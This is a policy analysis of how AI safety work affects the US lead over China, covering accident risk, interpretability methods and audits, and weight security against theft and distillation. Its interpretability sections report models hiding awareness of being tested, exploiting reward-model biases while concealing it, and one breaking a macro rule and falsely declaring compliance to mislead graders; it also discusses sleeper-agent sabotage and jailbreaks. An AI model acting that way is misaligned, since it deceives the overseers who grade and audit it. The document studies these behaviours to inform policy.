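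CNAS's *The United States Must Avoid AI's Chernobyl Moment* (2025) gives figures for the nuclear comparison. In the early 1970s, more than half of Americans supported expanding nuclear power. By 1984, five years after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, nearly two-thirds opposed it. Statistical analysis associates that accident with a 72% fall in reactor construction worldwide. After the 1986 Chernobyl disaster, countries were over 90% less likely to build nuclear plants.

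High interest rates and slower growth in electricity demand also discouraged American utilities from building reactors in the years around Three Mile Island, so the association does not establish how much of the fall the accidents caused. The change in opinion is clearer, and it supports Matheny's point about public acceptance.

His claim about the lead holds only if the United States would react to an accident more strongly than its rivals. The 72% is a worldwide figure, so an accident in one country also set back its competitors. If an American AI accident had the same effect, Chinese companies would also lose customers and building permits, and the distance between the two countries might stay the same. The United States could react more strongly wherever the accident took place. After the Fukushima disaster of 2011, the Japanese government halted its plans for new reactors, but Germany,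 on another continent, shut down all 17 of its nuclear plants. The most plausible route from an accident to a lost lead is public alarm, which an American government, answerable to voters and courts, would probably find harder to ignore than the Chinese government would.

Like nuclear plants, data centres are large and visible and need local permission, which exposes AI companies to such a reaction. But the use of AI is harder to stop, because AI is part of many different products, whereas a reactor has one main purpose. A hospital would be unlikely to give up its transcription software because a coding agent had attacked a network.

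Tan also expects developers to carry on. In his model, disasters short of extinction, or "warning shots", do not slow the race because the winner still takes everything. This prediction rests on the model's assumptions rather than on records of past accidents. Matheny's fear about public acceptance could also be right, since after an accident the United States could keep the best models but lose the race for adoption if its companies, hospitals and armed forces used them less.

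CNAS has since described the attack on Hugging Face as a warning shot. OpenAI lost weeks of training because of it but still released its next leading model on 3 September. The attack killed nobody and cut off no essential service, so it is a poor guide to the accident Matheny had in mind. If such an accident stopped American development for two years while rivals carried on, the delay would be more than three times as long as a lead of six and a half months. A review that added five days would then save time on average if it made the accident 0.7 percentage points less likely.

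## Judge what interpretability research has delivered

A five-day review prevents an accident only if the reviewers can find the fault. Ordinary tests show what a model does in the situations the reviewers thought to try. Interpretability researchers examine the model's internal computations, hoping to find faults that those tests miss, and some of them expect this ability to determine which country leads in AI.

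### The case that understanding brings leadership

In *AI Dominance Requires Interpretability and Standards for Transparency and Security*, Bau, McGrath and colleagues (2025) made this case to the officials drafting the AI Action Plan. They compare AI with medicine, where the leading companies rely on detailed knowledge of genes and chemistry instead of guessing at new drugs. They argue that AI companies cannot build many ambitious products today because their models fail in ways nobody can predict or control.

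Bau and colleagues also expect the most valuable thing in future models to be knowledge that people lack and will have to extract. Researchers have already drawn new concepts from AlphaZero, a program that plays chess and Go better than any human, and taught them to grandmasters. One of those players later became world champion, though Bau and colleagues don't claim the lessons were the reason.

Their second comparison is weaker. They write that AOL controlled Internet access for millions of people and still lost to companies such as Google, which made the web "interpretable" to its users. But Google won by organising what was on the web, not by explaining how the network worked, which would be closer to what interpretability does for a model.

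Their complaint about access is more specific. In March 2025, researchers studying reasoning models were using the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 because OpenAI, which had built such models earlier, gave outsiders no access to their internals. Among the big American developers, only Meta released large models openly. Bau and colleagues concluded that China had taken the lead in the newest interpretability work and that its open ecosystem would beat the closed American one.

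Their remedy is the National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), a system in which researchers send their code to the computers that hold a model, so the weights never leave the provider. They describe NDIF in one place as ruling out copying and in another as minimising the risk. The second description is more plausible, because a model's internal states reveal more about it than its answers do, and Chinese companies already learn a good deal from the answers. Bau directs NDIF, and two of his co-authors helped found organisations that do interpretability work for clients. These ties don't make their claims wrong, but a funder should also want evidence from other sources.

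Later evidence counts against the forecast about China but supports the complaint about access. Anthropic's researchers developed the most discussed new methods of 2026 on the company's own closed models. An outsider who checked one of these methods used an open Chinese model.

The Federation of American Scientists' policy memo *Accelerating AI Interpretability To Promote U.S. Technological Leadership* names three concrete uses for interpretability. If researchers knew how a model stores facts, they could replace outdated ones, such as the membership of an alliance, without retraining the model. They could also remove secrets or dangerous knowledge that it had memorised. Finally, they could learn why jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's safeguards, keep working. Developers can now discover these prompts only by trial and error.

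By the memo's own account, current techniques for editing facts and removing knowledge damage a model's performance elsewhere. An agency can also do part of each job more cheaply by giving the model up-to-date documents to read along with the question, keeping secrets out of the training data, and screening requests with a separate classifier. Interpretability would have to do better than these methods, but the memo doesn't compare them.

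It also reports that AI companies expect to need five to ten years to understand model internals reliably, while some experts expect AI with human-level abilities as early as 2027. The Federation treats that gap as a reason to accelerate the research, but a sceptical budget officer could see it as a reason to fund something that will be ready sooner. The memo recommends funding research, setting up joint projects with companies, and having agencies prefer interpretable models when they buy AI, but it admits that nobody can yet rank models by interpretability.

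DARPA has funded work on this problem before, through its Explainable AI programme, which ran from 2017 to 2021. The programme aimed to build systems that could explain their decisions to users without becoming less accurate. It produced a public collection of software and studies of how people respond to explanations, but it ended before ChatGPT was released.

### How the methods work

As a language model processes text, it keeps an internal list of thousands of numbers, called an activation, for each token. It revises this list in a series of steps called layers. All the methods below start from activations, so someone who can only exchange messages with the model can't use them.

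A linear probe is the simplest method. Researchers collect activations from two kinds of text, such as harmful and harmless requests, and fit weights w and a constant b that separate them:

score = w·h + b

Here h is the activation, and a high score means the request is probably harmful. A probe detects only what its makers chose to look for, and it doesn't show how the model uses the information.

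A sparse autoencoder (SAE) looks for concepts that nobody specified in advance. It is a small network that learns to rebuild each activation from a large dictionary of directions, d₁, d₂ and so on, using only a few of them at a time:

h ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …, with most of the f equal to zero

Researchers call each direction a feature and work out its meaning from the texts that activate it most strongly. One feature might respond to chocolate in recipes.

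Circuit tracing connects features into a chain of causes. It produces an attribution graph, which estimates how much each feature contributed to one output. For example, Anthropic's researchers gave Claude Opus 4.6 a sum whose answer was 491 and a calculating tool rigged to return 492. The model reported 491 and didn't mention the conflict. According to the graph, the model had already worked out an answer ending in 91 while reading the question, and this outweighed the tool's result.

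SAEs and attribution graphs have taught researchers a lot, but their outputs still need expert reading, as Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) explains. The company's newer method, which Frazier and Rozenshtein hold up as an example of an underfunded science, produces ordinary sentences. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, start with two copies of the model under study. One copy learns to turn an activation, h, into a short text. The other sees only that text and tries to rebuild the activation, producing ĥ. Training rewards the pair for bringing ĥ close to h, and the researchers score the result by the share of variation it captures:

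FVE = 1 − (average of |h − ĥ|²) / (average of |h − h̄|²)

where h̄ is the average activation. Perfect reconstruction scores 1, and guessing the average every time scores 0. The natural language autoencoders (NLAs) in the paper reached 0.6 to 0.8.

This score does not require the sentences to be true or even readable. The researchers therefore first trained both copies on summaries written by another Claude model, which kept the text in plain English. They also checked for a hidden code by paraphrasing the explanations or translating them into French, and reconstruction became only slightly less accurate. But the explanations contained many false statements, and further training did not reduce them. For example, when given a passage about Korean historical records, an NLA named a source that the passage never mentions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore trust general themes more than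 details, and trust a claim more when it recurs over several tokens.

The Jacobian lens, which Gurnee and colleagues (2026) introduced in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, produces a list of words instead of sentences. For each layer ℓ, they calculate how a small change in the activation would alter the model's final layer, at that point in the text and later, and average the result over a thousand prompts:

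J = average of ∂h(final) / ∂h(ℓ)

Multiplying a new activation by J and then applying the model's usual output step ranks the words that the activation tends to make the model say. The averaging removes effects specific to one prompt and leaves "verbalizable representations", which are concepts that the model could put into words, whether or not it does.

The model also uses these concepts in its reasoning. When the researchers asked a model to work out 3² − 2 while writing an unrelated sentence, the lens displayed 9 and then 7. When they replaced "Spanish" with "French" inside a model that was reading a Spanish passage, it answered that the passage was in French but kept writing in Spanish. The lens therefore captures only part of what the model computes, missing the more automatic part. It also handles only single-token concepts, though the researchers describe extensions for longer ones.

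### Findings before release

Anthropic used NLAs to audit Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview before releasing them. Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian, Arabic or another language. In one transcript, the NLA's text referred to Russian before the word "vodka", the first plausible cue in the user's message, and long before the model produced any Russian. The researchers therefore suspected that some training examples were faulty, with the question translated into English but the answer left in its original language. They searched the training data and found such examples.

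This result is useful because the researchers confirmed it independently, but it is modest, since any user could see the fault and the tool only helped explain it.

The audits also examined whether models recognise tests without saying so. If a model behaves well because it has recognised a test, the test makes the model look safer than it is. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues sampled 50 tokens from each transcript and counted the transcript as "aware" if the NLA's text for any of those tokens referred to an evaluation. On ten of 16 evaluations, more than 5% of transcripts counted as aware, and on seven of those ten the model never mentioned a test in its output. For comparison, the method flagged two of 50 ordinary coding sessions, both of which were about designing evaluations.

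Nobody can check directly what a model "believes", so the researchers varied the conditions. When they rewrote test questions to look like real requests, the NLA readings fell or stayed level. But on a test of whether the model would resort to blackmail, the NLA detected less awareness of being tested than the model expressed in its written reasoning, which suggests that sampling 50 tokens misses a lot. Asking the model afterwards whether it had been in a test takes almost no effort, but it depends on an honest answer.

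Gurnee and colleagues used the Jacobian lens to suppress models' representations of being in a test. Some models then showed previously hidden malicious tendencies. A developer who relied only on the original test would have passed such a model too easily.

In the audit of Mythos Preview, an NLA helped to interpret a small act of apparent deception. The model had been told not to use macros, a kind of programming shortcut, but it used one and added a line to its code declaring that it had not. The NLA's text described the line as a way to mislead whoever graded the task, though the model's visible output contained no such reasoning. A reviewer with only the code could have caught the false declaration, but would have had to guess whether it was deliberate.

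Fraser-Taliente and colleagues present all these findings as diagnoses and don't describe a release that Anthropic approved or stopped because of one. A government that wants faster deployment needs evidence of such a case, because an audit can be informative without changing the decision.

### The search for a hidden objective

An exercise with a known answer is a cleaner test of interpretability. In 2025, Anthropic researchers trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and had teams of auditors search for it. The model's training text included invented documents about a fictional University of Oxford paper, which listed 52 biases of reward models, the automatic graders that score a language model's answers during training. For example, these graders supposedly gave higher scores to recipes with chocolate and lower scores to answers that recommended seeing a doctor. The researchers then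 taught the model to act on 47 of the biases and to conceal that it was doing so. To win, a team had to discover that the model was exploiting known errors in its grader.

In the early versions of the game, automated auditors with an SAE could succeed if the SAE had been trained on the same data as the model, including the invented documents, but failed if it had been trained on other text. So the SAE may have helped mainly by searching the training data for incriminating documents. Sam Marks, one of the game's designers, acknowledged that searching the data by meaning, without any interpretability tools, had proved a good alternative.

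Fraser-Taliente and colleagues repeated the game in 2026 with Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the auditor. This time, the NLA and the SAE were trained only on general text. The researchers let every auditor talk to the model and varied the other tools each auditor had.

| Training data the auditor could search | Effect of adding an NLA | Effect of adding an SAE |
|---|---|---|
| None | Auditors could find the root cause | No reliable gain |
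| Only the early training text, with the invented documents | No gain, because search already worked well | No reliable gain |
| All of it | Auditors succeeded more often | No reliable gain |

Auditors with all the data assumed the fault came from the later stages of training and looked there first. They did worse than auditors with only the early text.

The first row contains the strongest evidence for interpretability, since no earlier tool had reliably succeeded without training data, but this evidence has weaknesses. The researchers changed the grading rules to give more credit for evidence from inside the model, which they thought the old rules undervalued. They also trained the NLA at a layer where earlier research had found signs of the hidden objective. An NLA at a later layer revealed individual biases but not the idea that connected them, and an auditor of an unfamiliar model would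 not know which layer to choose. The model had learned its objective from documents that described it in words, which perhaps made the objective unusually easy to put back into words. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues themselves worry that some dangerous information, such as the secret trigger for a planted fault, may not be expressible in language.

### Google DeepMind's negative result

In March 2025, researchers at Google DeepMind announced that they were giving SAE research a lower priority. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues had reasoned that if SAEs could ever expose deception, they should already help with some easier task that people care about. They chose the task of detecting harmful requests, including requests disguised by jailbreaks that were new to the detector.

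They worked with a 9-billion-weight version of Gemma, Google's open model, and used 4,046 requests for training and 3,850 of a different kind for the final test. The test set contained new jailbreaks, as well as requests that only looked harmful, such as an instruction to repeat a dangerous sentence in capital letters. The researchers expected a detector built on a few SAE features to do well on this test because it would have fewer chances to learn accidental patterns.

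Ordinary linear probes were almost perfect, even on the new jailbreaks. A detector built on a single SAE feature could not fit the training examples. A detector using about 20 features could fit them, but it did clearly worse than the probes on the final test. Giving the SAE further training on conversations closed only about half the gap. Probes also did worse when given the SAE's reconstruction instead of the original activation, so the SAE had probably discarded relevant information.

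The SAEs did help to expose flaws in the researchers' own data, such as requests in one group that tended to end in brackets. But *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) found that simple methods could detect such flaws about as well. It also found that adding SAEs to combinations of standard detectors did not consistently improve them. The two studies share at least two authors, Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda, so they are less independent than they look.

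*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* applied SAEs to language models with random weights, which had learned nothing. In many settings, these SAEs scored about as well on common quality measures as SAEs applied to trained models. A funder who pays for higher scores on these measures may therefore get nothing useful.

Marks objected to the DeepMind team's interpretation of its result. He argued that even a perfect SAE might not beat a probe at sorting requests, because the researchers never used the one thing that interpretability adds, a person's understanding of what the features mean. A fairer experiment would let someone read the features and remove the irrelevant ones. He had done this himself to stop a classifier from using gender as a shortcut, without any examples labelled by gender. He later accepted that deleting gendered words also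 did well on that task.

One of the DeepMind researchers replied that the request experiment was only part of the reason for the decision. Several other attempts had failed, SAEs had many technical flaws, and the few successes seemed contrived. The researcher argued that good uses should be easier to find if SAEs were as good as people had hoped.

The two sides agreed on more by the end of the exchange than they had at the start. Marks argued that when a simple method wins, people should think less of interpretability in general, not only of SAEs. He still expects it to be valuable where developers can't collect data that isolates the behaviour they fear, such as when telling apart a model that gives the true answer from one that gives the answer its user believes. Another participant doubted that this would arise often, since a developer could spend the same effort on collecting better data.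 They didn't settle how often it would, and much of the case for public funding depends on the answer.

Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025) are harsher. In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, they claim that years of effort to reverse-engineer models have failed to provide insight into their behaviour, and blame a flawed assumption at the root of the field. But a year later, Anthropic traced Opus 4.6's Russian answers to faulty translations, so the research has provided some insight. DeepMind's evidence fits a milder criticism, that the field has received more effort than its results justify. Smith and colleagues themselves suspected that researchers had overinvested in SAEs.

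### When a simpler method will do

In these experiments, SAEs performed worse than probes or only matched simpler methods when the investigator already knew what to look for and had good examples of it. In the auditing game, NLAs did not help auditors when a search led them straight to the invented documents. NLAs helped auditors who had no training data and those who had all of it but tended to search the wrong part.

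A company auditing its own model can search the training data, which a government testing centre usually lacks. When the centre examines an open-weight Chinese model, it has only the weights. NLAs succeeded under these conditions, where no earlier tool had done so reliably. If the centre can only exchange ordinary messages with a closed American model, it has neither the weights nor the training data, and no method in this section will work until the company grants access to the model's internals. Such access may help the centre more than another research grant.

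Marks doesn't count probes as interpretability when they only classify inputs, because they don't show how the model works. But probes need the same access to activations as interpretability methods, and Smith and colleagues recommend them as a low-compute way to monitor frontier models for unsafe behaviour. A programme that funded only explanations of how models work would exclude the most dependable of the tools considered here.

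### Has interpretability made a model better or cheaper?

There is little evidence that interpretability research directly improves capability. The search that explained the Russian answers should lead to a better product, because developers can remove the faulty training examples it found. But nobody has published how much time it saved, or whether engineers would soon have found the examples without it.

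Gurnee and colleagues derived a training method from the Jacobian lens. If a model reasons with concepts it could put into words, teaching it what to say about its conduct might change that conduct. They trained a model to state ethical principles when interrupted and asked to reflect. Its behaviour improved in uninterrupted conversations, although the researchers had not trained that behaviour directly. When they suppressed the new concepts inside the model, most of the improvement disappeared. The method contributes to safety training, but it doesn't make the model more capable or cheaper.

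The scientific uses that Bau and colleagues describe could matter more for national advantage. Besides the chess concepts, researchers have extracted tens of thousands of features from Evo 2, a model of biological sequences, and are searching them for new findings about genomes. Amodei made the same argument in a 2025 essay, noting that AI predicts DNA and protein data well but that its predictions often give biologists no insight. A discovery made this way would be a benefit that safety testing can't provide. The features Bau and colleagues described in March 2025 were still being analyzed and had not yet led to a drug.

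Reading a model's internals also takes compute. An NLA generates about 500 tokens for each activation, so reading a 10,000-token transcript in full means generating five million. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to read a longer transcript in full, and an agent that works for hours can easily produce one. They therefore read selected passages, which requires someone to guess where the problems are.

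### A test for funders

A funder who wants to know whether interpretability speeds deployment should look for a use of AI that an agency or company refused after ordinary testing, then approved because of evidence from inside the model. The system should also have gone on to work as that evidence predicted. Anthropic's audits don't qualify, because nobody has shown that the releases would have gone differently without the interpretability tools.

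The funder could run a trial instead of waiting for such a case. An independent group would plant a different fault in each of 20 models and mix them with sound ones. Two teams with equal budgets would audit all of them. Both could question the models and run any tests they liked, but only one could read the internals. Suppose this team found six faults that the other missed, and missed none that the other found. If reading the internals made no difference, a split that lopsided would occur only about 3% of the time. The official who approves deployments would then decide on each model twice, once from each team's report, without knowing which team had written it.

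The sound models matter as much as the faulty ones because they show how often a tool raises false alarms. A tool might catch every case of deception but also flag 4% of honest transcripts, the rate at which NLAs flagged ordinary coding sessions for awareness of tests. If one transcript in a thousand is deceptive, that tool would raise about 40 false alarms for each real one. An investigator with time to check can tolerate that, but an official who must approve or reject a system can't treat an alarm as proof. The lack of an alarm wouldn't reassure anyone either, unless the trial had measured how often the tool misses a fault.

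Interpretability could help more directly by meeting legal requirements. Amodei points out that developers can't use opaque models for some decisions because the law requires an explanation for each one. Reliable explanations would therefore open a market that accuracy testing can't. But each explanation would have to give the true reason for that particular decision. NLAs do worst at such specific claims, and a lender that gave a customer an invented reason for refusing a loan would be worse off than one that had used a simpler model.

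### Whether rivals could copy it

If interpretability passed the test, other countries could copy the published methods quickly. Anthropic released code for training NLAs, and the website Neuronpedia (2026) lets anyone try NLAs on open models. The main stage of training NLAs for the 27-billion-weight Gemma 3 took a day and a half on 16 high-end chips, which any serious Chinese laboratory can afford.

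The Jacobian lens needs even fewer resources. Nanda, who leads language model interpretability research at Google DeepMind, reproduced its core results on Qwen 3.6, an open model from Alibaba, and found that ten short prompts could replace the original thousand. In his contribution to Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues' *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), he expects the lens to be moderately useful for suggesting hypotheses, but to give many false positives and no guarantee of catching everything important. He adds that almost no existing technique meets that higher standard. Hugging Face's *J-Space*, by an independent author, also reproduces a small example on an open model.

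Secrecy would keep the methods from rivals for a while, but it would also prevent this kind of checking, which a young field with many false positives badly needs. The United States keeps part of the benefit even when the method is public. A Chinese laboratory can't use an NLA to inspect Claude without Claude's weights, whereas American researchers can inspect any Chinese model whose weights are free to download. Whoever audits a model also keeps the knowledge of its faults and the repairs that follow. The national advantage therefore depends less on who invents the tools than on who applies them to more models and acts on the results sooner.

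## Judge how far securing models protects a national lead

Anthropic's advantage in inspecting Claude lasts only while the model's weights stay secret. A rival who steals the weights has the model. Copying Claude's answers or learning how Anthropic trained it would also give a rival part of what the company paid to develop.

### How a lead leaks

Stealing a model's weights is the fastest way to transfer a lead, because the thief needs only enough chips to run the model, and Chinese companies can rent those abroad. 80,000 Hours describes four Chinese engineers who flew to Malaysia in 2025 to train a model on rented servers, with 15 hard drives of training data in each suitcase. They planned to fly home with the trained model, which was their own, but a stolen model could be carried the same way.

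The Cipher Brief's *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority*, an opinion piece from before the Action Plan, argues that the most valuable weights may belong to models that nobody outside their developer has seen. Developers use unreleased models to speed up their own research, and a thief could do the same or distil them into smaller, cheaper models. Nobody could detect the loss from public test scores until the thief released a model.

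Stolen research methods take longer to put to use but stay useful for longer, because they help build the next model as well as the current one. These methods include ways of choosing training data and keeping a long training run stable. A company can guard the documents and code that describe them, but engineers who change jobs still remember what they learned.

Securing a model's weights doesn't prevent distillation, because the copyist questions the model as a customer would. A developer can check who its customers are, limit their usage, look for suspicious patterns and reveal less of the model's reasoning, but it can't prevent distillation completely while it sells access. Osmonbekov (2026) points out in *Anthropic’s Alibaba fight raises a trillion-dollar question for IPO* that American export controls don't cover large-scale unauthorised distillation either.

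Sabotage damages the leader's capability without giving the rival any new one. Researchers have built "sleeper agent" models that behave well in evaluations and misbehave later, and the Cipher Brief article warns that China could plant such faults in models meant for American defence systems or power grids. Its evidence comes from laboratories, not from a real attack. An army that discovered a planted fault might have to withdraw the system, so sabotage threatens military use and adoption more than it threatens top test scores. Strict control over who can change weights and training data makes sabotage harder.

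### RAND's five security levels

In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), Sella Nevo and other researchers at RAND defined five security levels (SL). Each level describes the strongest attacker that a developer could probably keep from stealing its weights.

| Level | Strongest attacker it should stop |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Professionals who look for easy targets |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders |
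| SL4 | Leading state cyber agencies in their routine operations |
| SL5 | The most capable states when the theft is a top priority |

The scale covers only theft of the weights. A company at SL5 that sold the public access to its model would still be open to distillation.

Nevo later proposed a national programme to reach the fifth level, SL5, in an essay for the Institute for Progress (IFP). When he wrote it, Google DeepMind planned to reach only SL2 for models that could substantially help someone cause mass casualties. OpenAI had promised no specific security measures for models that made chemical or biological terrorism more likely. According to Nevo, no facility could both make full use of a frontier model and defend it against a top-priority operation by a leading state.

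### What the fifth level would take

Nevo wants the White House to coordinate a "sprint" of two to three years covering software, hardware, staff, buildings and continuous testing. DARPA would develop tools that rewrite insecure software and prove mathematically that critical parts work as intended. Other agencies would screen staff, map the supply chain for hidden weaknesses and help chipmakers build hardware that resists tampering. American intelligence and military hackers would attack the most important AI systems every quarter, sometimes with an employee's login, to test their defences.

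The plan for the data centres has three steps. Agencies would first study whether existing sites could be converted. They would then build small pilot centres that run models but don't train them. These could serve government customers immediately and securely hold a model that turned out to be dangerous after training. Full-scale centres would follow, owned by the government and run with companies, much like the Energy Department's national laboratories.

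Nevo expects the full-scale centres to require tens of billions of dollars and does not estimate the cost of the rest of the programme. Even $20 billion would be 500 times the $40 million announced for AI Forge.

He gives no figure for the burden on researchers either, so a legislator can't weigh the plan against a slower pace of research. Under his measures, staff would reach the weights only through interfaces that limit how much data can leave, and they would have to do some work on the most sensitive material on a network with no outside connection. Only vetted people could enter the secure centres. An engineer who can now copy a model to a test machine in minutes might have to request permission and wait.

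Vetting could also drive away talented researchers. 80,000 Hours reports that more than half of the world's top AI researchers took their first degree in China, and Qian finds that most Chinese-origin researchers at American institutions stay there. If many left because of vetting, they could take their knowledge of American methods to Chinese companies, causing the kind of leak that vetting is meant to prevent.

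Nevo responds to worries about speed by arguing that the country should develop the tools now and decide later how strictly to apply them. He calls this "optionality" and says that it does not by itself slow AI progress. That is convincing for research on secure software and chips, most of which can go on without disturbing a developer's work. It is less convincing for secure data centres. If nobody has built one when a model worth stealing appears, the country will need years to build it, but a centre kept ready and unused ties up chips that companies could be training on.

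### The record of theft and copying

Published cases of outright theft are few. In 2023, an intruder got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and exposed details of how the company designed its AI, according to The Cipher Brief. A year later, American prosecutors charged a former Google employee with stealing AI trade secrets. Both cases concern research methods. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic vs Alibaba* reported in 2026 that the White House suspected China had already had access to Anthropic's Mythos model. That access could mean a borrowed login or a copy of the weights, and only a copy would let China keep the model permanently.

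Companies and officials have made much more detailed accusations about distillation. OpenAI has complained of it since early 2025. In February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate more than 16 million exchanges with Claude (Fortune, 2026). Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reports that Michael Kratsios, the head of the White House science office, made a similar accusation for the government in April. He said that copying lets foreign companies release models that appear to match American ones at a fraction of the cost.

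In June, *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities* (Freifeld, 2026) reported on a letter in which Anthropic attributed 28.8 million exchanges between 22 April and 5 June to Alibaba. In September, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) raised the figure and added other companies. The daily averages below are calculated from the September report's totals.

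| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges, at least | Average per day | Main use, according to Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | 151 million | 1.6 million | Collecting Claude's reasoning to train its Qwen models |
| Moonshot | May to July | 23 million | 250,000 | Answering its own customers with Claude and keeping at least some of the exchanges |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | 12.1 million | 860,000 | The same as Moonshot |
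| Zhipu (Z.ai) | 17 days in June and July | 3.4 million | 200,000 | Cleaning and grading training data |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | 400,000 | 20,000 | Replaying its own users' sessions through Claude |

Anthropic also says that SenseTime bought recorded conversations from resellers and that MiniMax set up a shell company to sell access to American models.

The two Alibaba counts overlap, so if Anthropic used the same method both times, at most 28.8 million of the 151 million exchanges took place before 6 June. At least 122 million followed in eight weeks, at more than three times the earlier daily rate. Either Alibaba copied more after Anthropic accused it, or Anthropic missed most of the traffic in its first count.

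On 8 September 2026, the National Security Agency (NSA), CISA and the FBI published a joint advisory naming six companies, all of which except StepFun are also on Anthropic's September list. The agencies wrote that distillation campaigns "form the core" of these companies' development strategy, as CyberScoop reported. They also judged that the Chinese government was probably aware of the copying. SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) notes that the agencies presented no direct evidence that the state directed it.

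The Chinese embassy denied the White House's April accusation, calling it "pure slander", according to PC Gamer's *White House's claim that China is engaged in deliberate industrial-scale campaigns*. China has since also defended distillation itself. On the Trivium China Podcast, the advisory firm Trivium says China argues that a ban on the technique would be an unfair trading practice and proof that the United States seeks technological hegemony. Distillation is common, and in October 2024 OpenAI itself encouraged developers to distil its leading models through its paid service, according to Techzine's *Distillation is a major issue for AI labs*. But the American complaint concerns fake accounts and broken terms of use, which a general defence of distillation doesn't address.

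### How much the copying helped

Outsiders can't check Anthropic's counts without its logs, and the company gains if Washington acts against its competitors. The agencies may have intelligence of their own, but their public advisory also refers to company disclosures, so the agreement between the two lists is weaker confirmation than it looks.

Even accurate counts wouldn't measure how much capability was transferred. Zhipu used most of its exchanges to clean data it had already collected. Moonshot forwarded almost 300,000 customer requests to Claude in one ten-day period. Anthropic says that Moonshot saved at least some of these exchanges, but not how many it used for training. Techzine adds that Alibaba's campaign may not have succeeded, because new American models detect copying and give less useful answers.

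The dates raise another doubt. According to SecureWorld's summary of the advisory, DeepSeek's campaign targeted Claude 3.7, GPT-5 and several other models, and contributed to training its own V3 and R1. But DeepSeek first released V3 and R1 in the winter of 2024–25, before most of those American models existed, so the American models' answers can only have shaped later versions. The agencies also say that Moonshot used Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. Anthropic launched Fable 5 after 5 June, and by 17 July Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) had reported on Kimi K3. Six weeks is long enough to refine a model, but probably too short for Fable 5's answers to have been the basis of its training.

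In the blog post *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be*, the researcher Beren (2026) agrees that a stronger model's answers give a reasoning model an excellent start, but denies that they are the main cause of Chinese progress or that Chinese laboratories would slow down much without them. The Institute for Progress, by contrast, estimates that distillation closes about half the gap. Neither claim rests on an experiment comparing a Chinese laboratory with and without access to American models.

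Chinese companies achieve so much with so little computing power that their results need explaining. In 2025, Anthropic alone spent more than ten times as much on computing power as MiniMax and Zhipu combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). Talent, published research and efficient engineering could explain much of what the Chinese companies achieve with less, and so could copying. Large-scale copying is reasonably well established, since several American companies and three agencies report it. Its effect on the lead is uncertain, anywhere from a few weeks to the six months or so that the Institute for Progress's estimate implies.

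### A calculation with assumed numbers

The value of better security depends on how likely a theft is, how much of the lead it would erase and how long the lead is. Only the last of these has a published measurement, so the other numbers here are assumptions that show the method. Suppose the lead, L, is 6.5 months. Better security cuts the yearly chance of a major theft from p₀ = 40% to p₁ = 10%, and a theft would erase a share s = 80% of the lead. The expected saving each year is

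(p₀ − p₁) × s × L = 0.30 × 0.80 × 6.5 ≈ 1.6 months

Security then helps the lead overall if it sets research back by less than 1.6 months a year, or 13%. This limit depends heavily on the assumptions, as these savings for a 6.5-month lead show.

| Assumed cut in the yearly chance of theft | Theft erases 80% of the lead | 40% | 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| From 40% to 10% | 47 days | 24 days | 12 days |
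| From 40% to 30% | 16 days | 8 days | 4 days |
| From 10% to 5% | 8 days | 4 days | 2 days |

The initial 40% is hard to confirm or reject. If it had applied in each of the past three years, there would be a 22% chance of no major theft, so three years without one would not rule it out. A victim may also not notice that someone has copied its files.

The 80% is just as doubtful, and could be too high or too low. A thief who took the weights once, but not the methods, would fall behind again as the leader trained newer models with far more computing power. The leader would regain part of its lead, whereas strict security slows research every year whether or not anyone attacks. But a stolen model that could do AI research might help the thief build the next one. CNAS (2026) makes this argument about distillation, saying that Chinese developers lock in gains with each generation of American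 models they copy, just as AI comes close to accelerating its own development. It points out that MiniMax already claims its M2.7 model assisted in its own training.

The length of the lead is uncertain too. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 explains that companies launch models only every few weeks or months, so a single release can change the measured gap overnight.

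Applying the same reasoning to distillation suggests a different priority. If copying closes half of a 13-month gap, ending it could eventually add as much as 6.5 months to the lead. A defence that removed only a quarter of copying's effect would add a one-time 1.6 months, and would burden customers more than researchers. The fifth security level would not help against distillation. If Beren is right, however, stopping distillation would gain far less, and protecting unreleased weights and methods becomes relatively more important. A government that can't yet tell which view is right should fund cheap defences against both distillation and theft before it commits tens of billions to stopping one of them.

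### If capabilities spread anyway

The most serious objection is that security only delays the inevitable spread of AI capabilities. *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation*, a RAND study (Sytsma 2026), models governments trying to keep dangerous AI capabilities from actors they don't trust. An actor wants a capability when its value exceeds the cost of acquiring it. That cost falls once someone has shown that the capability is possible, because hardware improves, algorithms become more efficient and knowledge spreads. More and more actors therefore want it, so controls can weaken even if policy never changes, and enforcement may eventually cost more than a government can sustain.

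Measures that raise the cost buy time. A simple calculation with assumed numbers shows how much. If the cost halves every h months and a control multiplies it by k, the control delays an actor by

h × log₂ k months

If costs halved every six months, a control that made a capability four times as expensive would gain twelve months. Doubling the cost again would gain only six more. Sytsma recommends using the time to build defences against the harm itself, especially controls on the other ingredients needed to turn an AI capability into a weapon. Those ingredients may remain scarce after the models are widely available.

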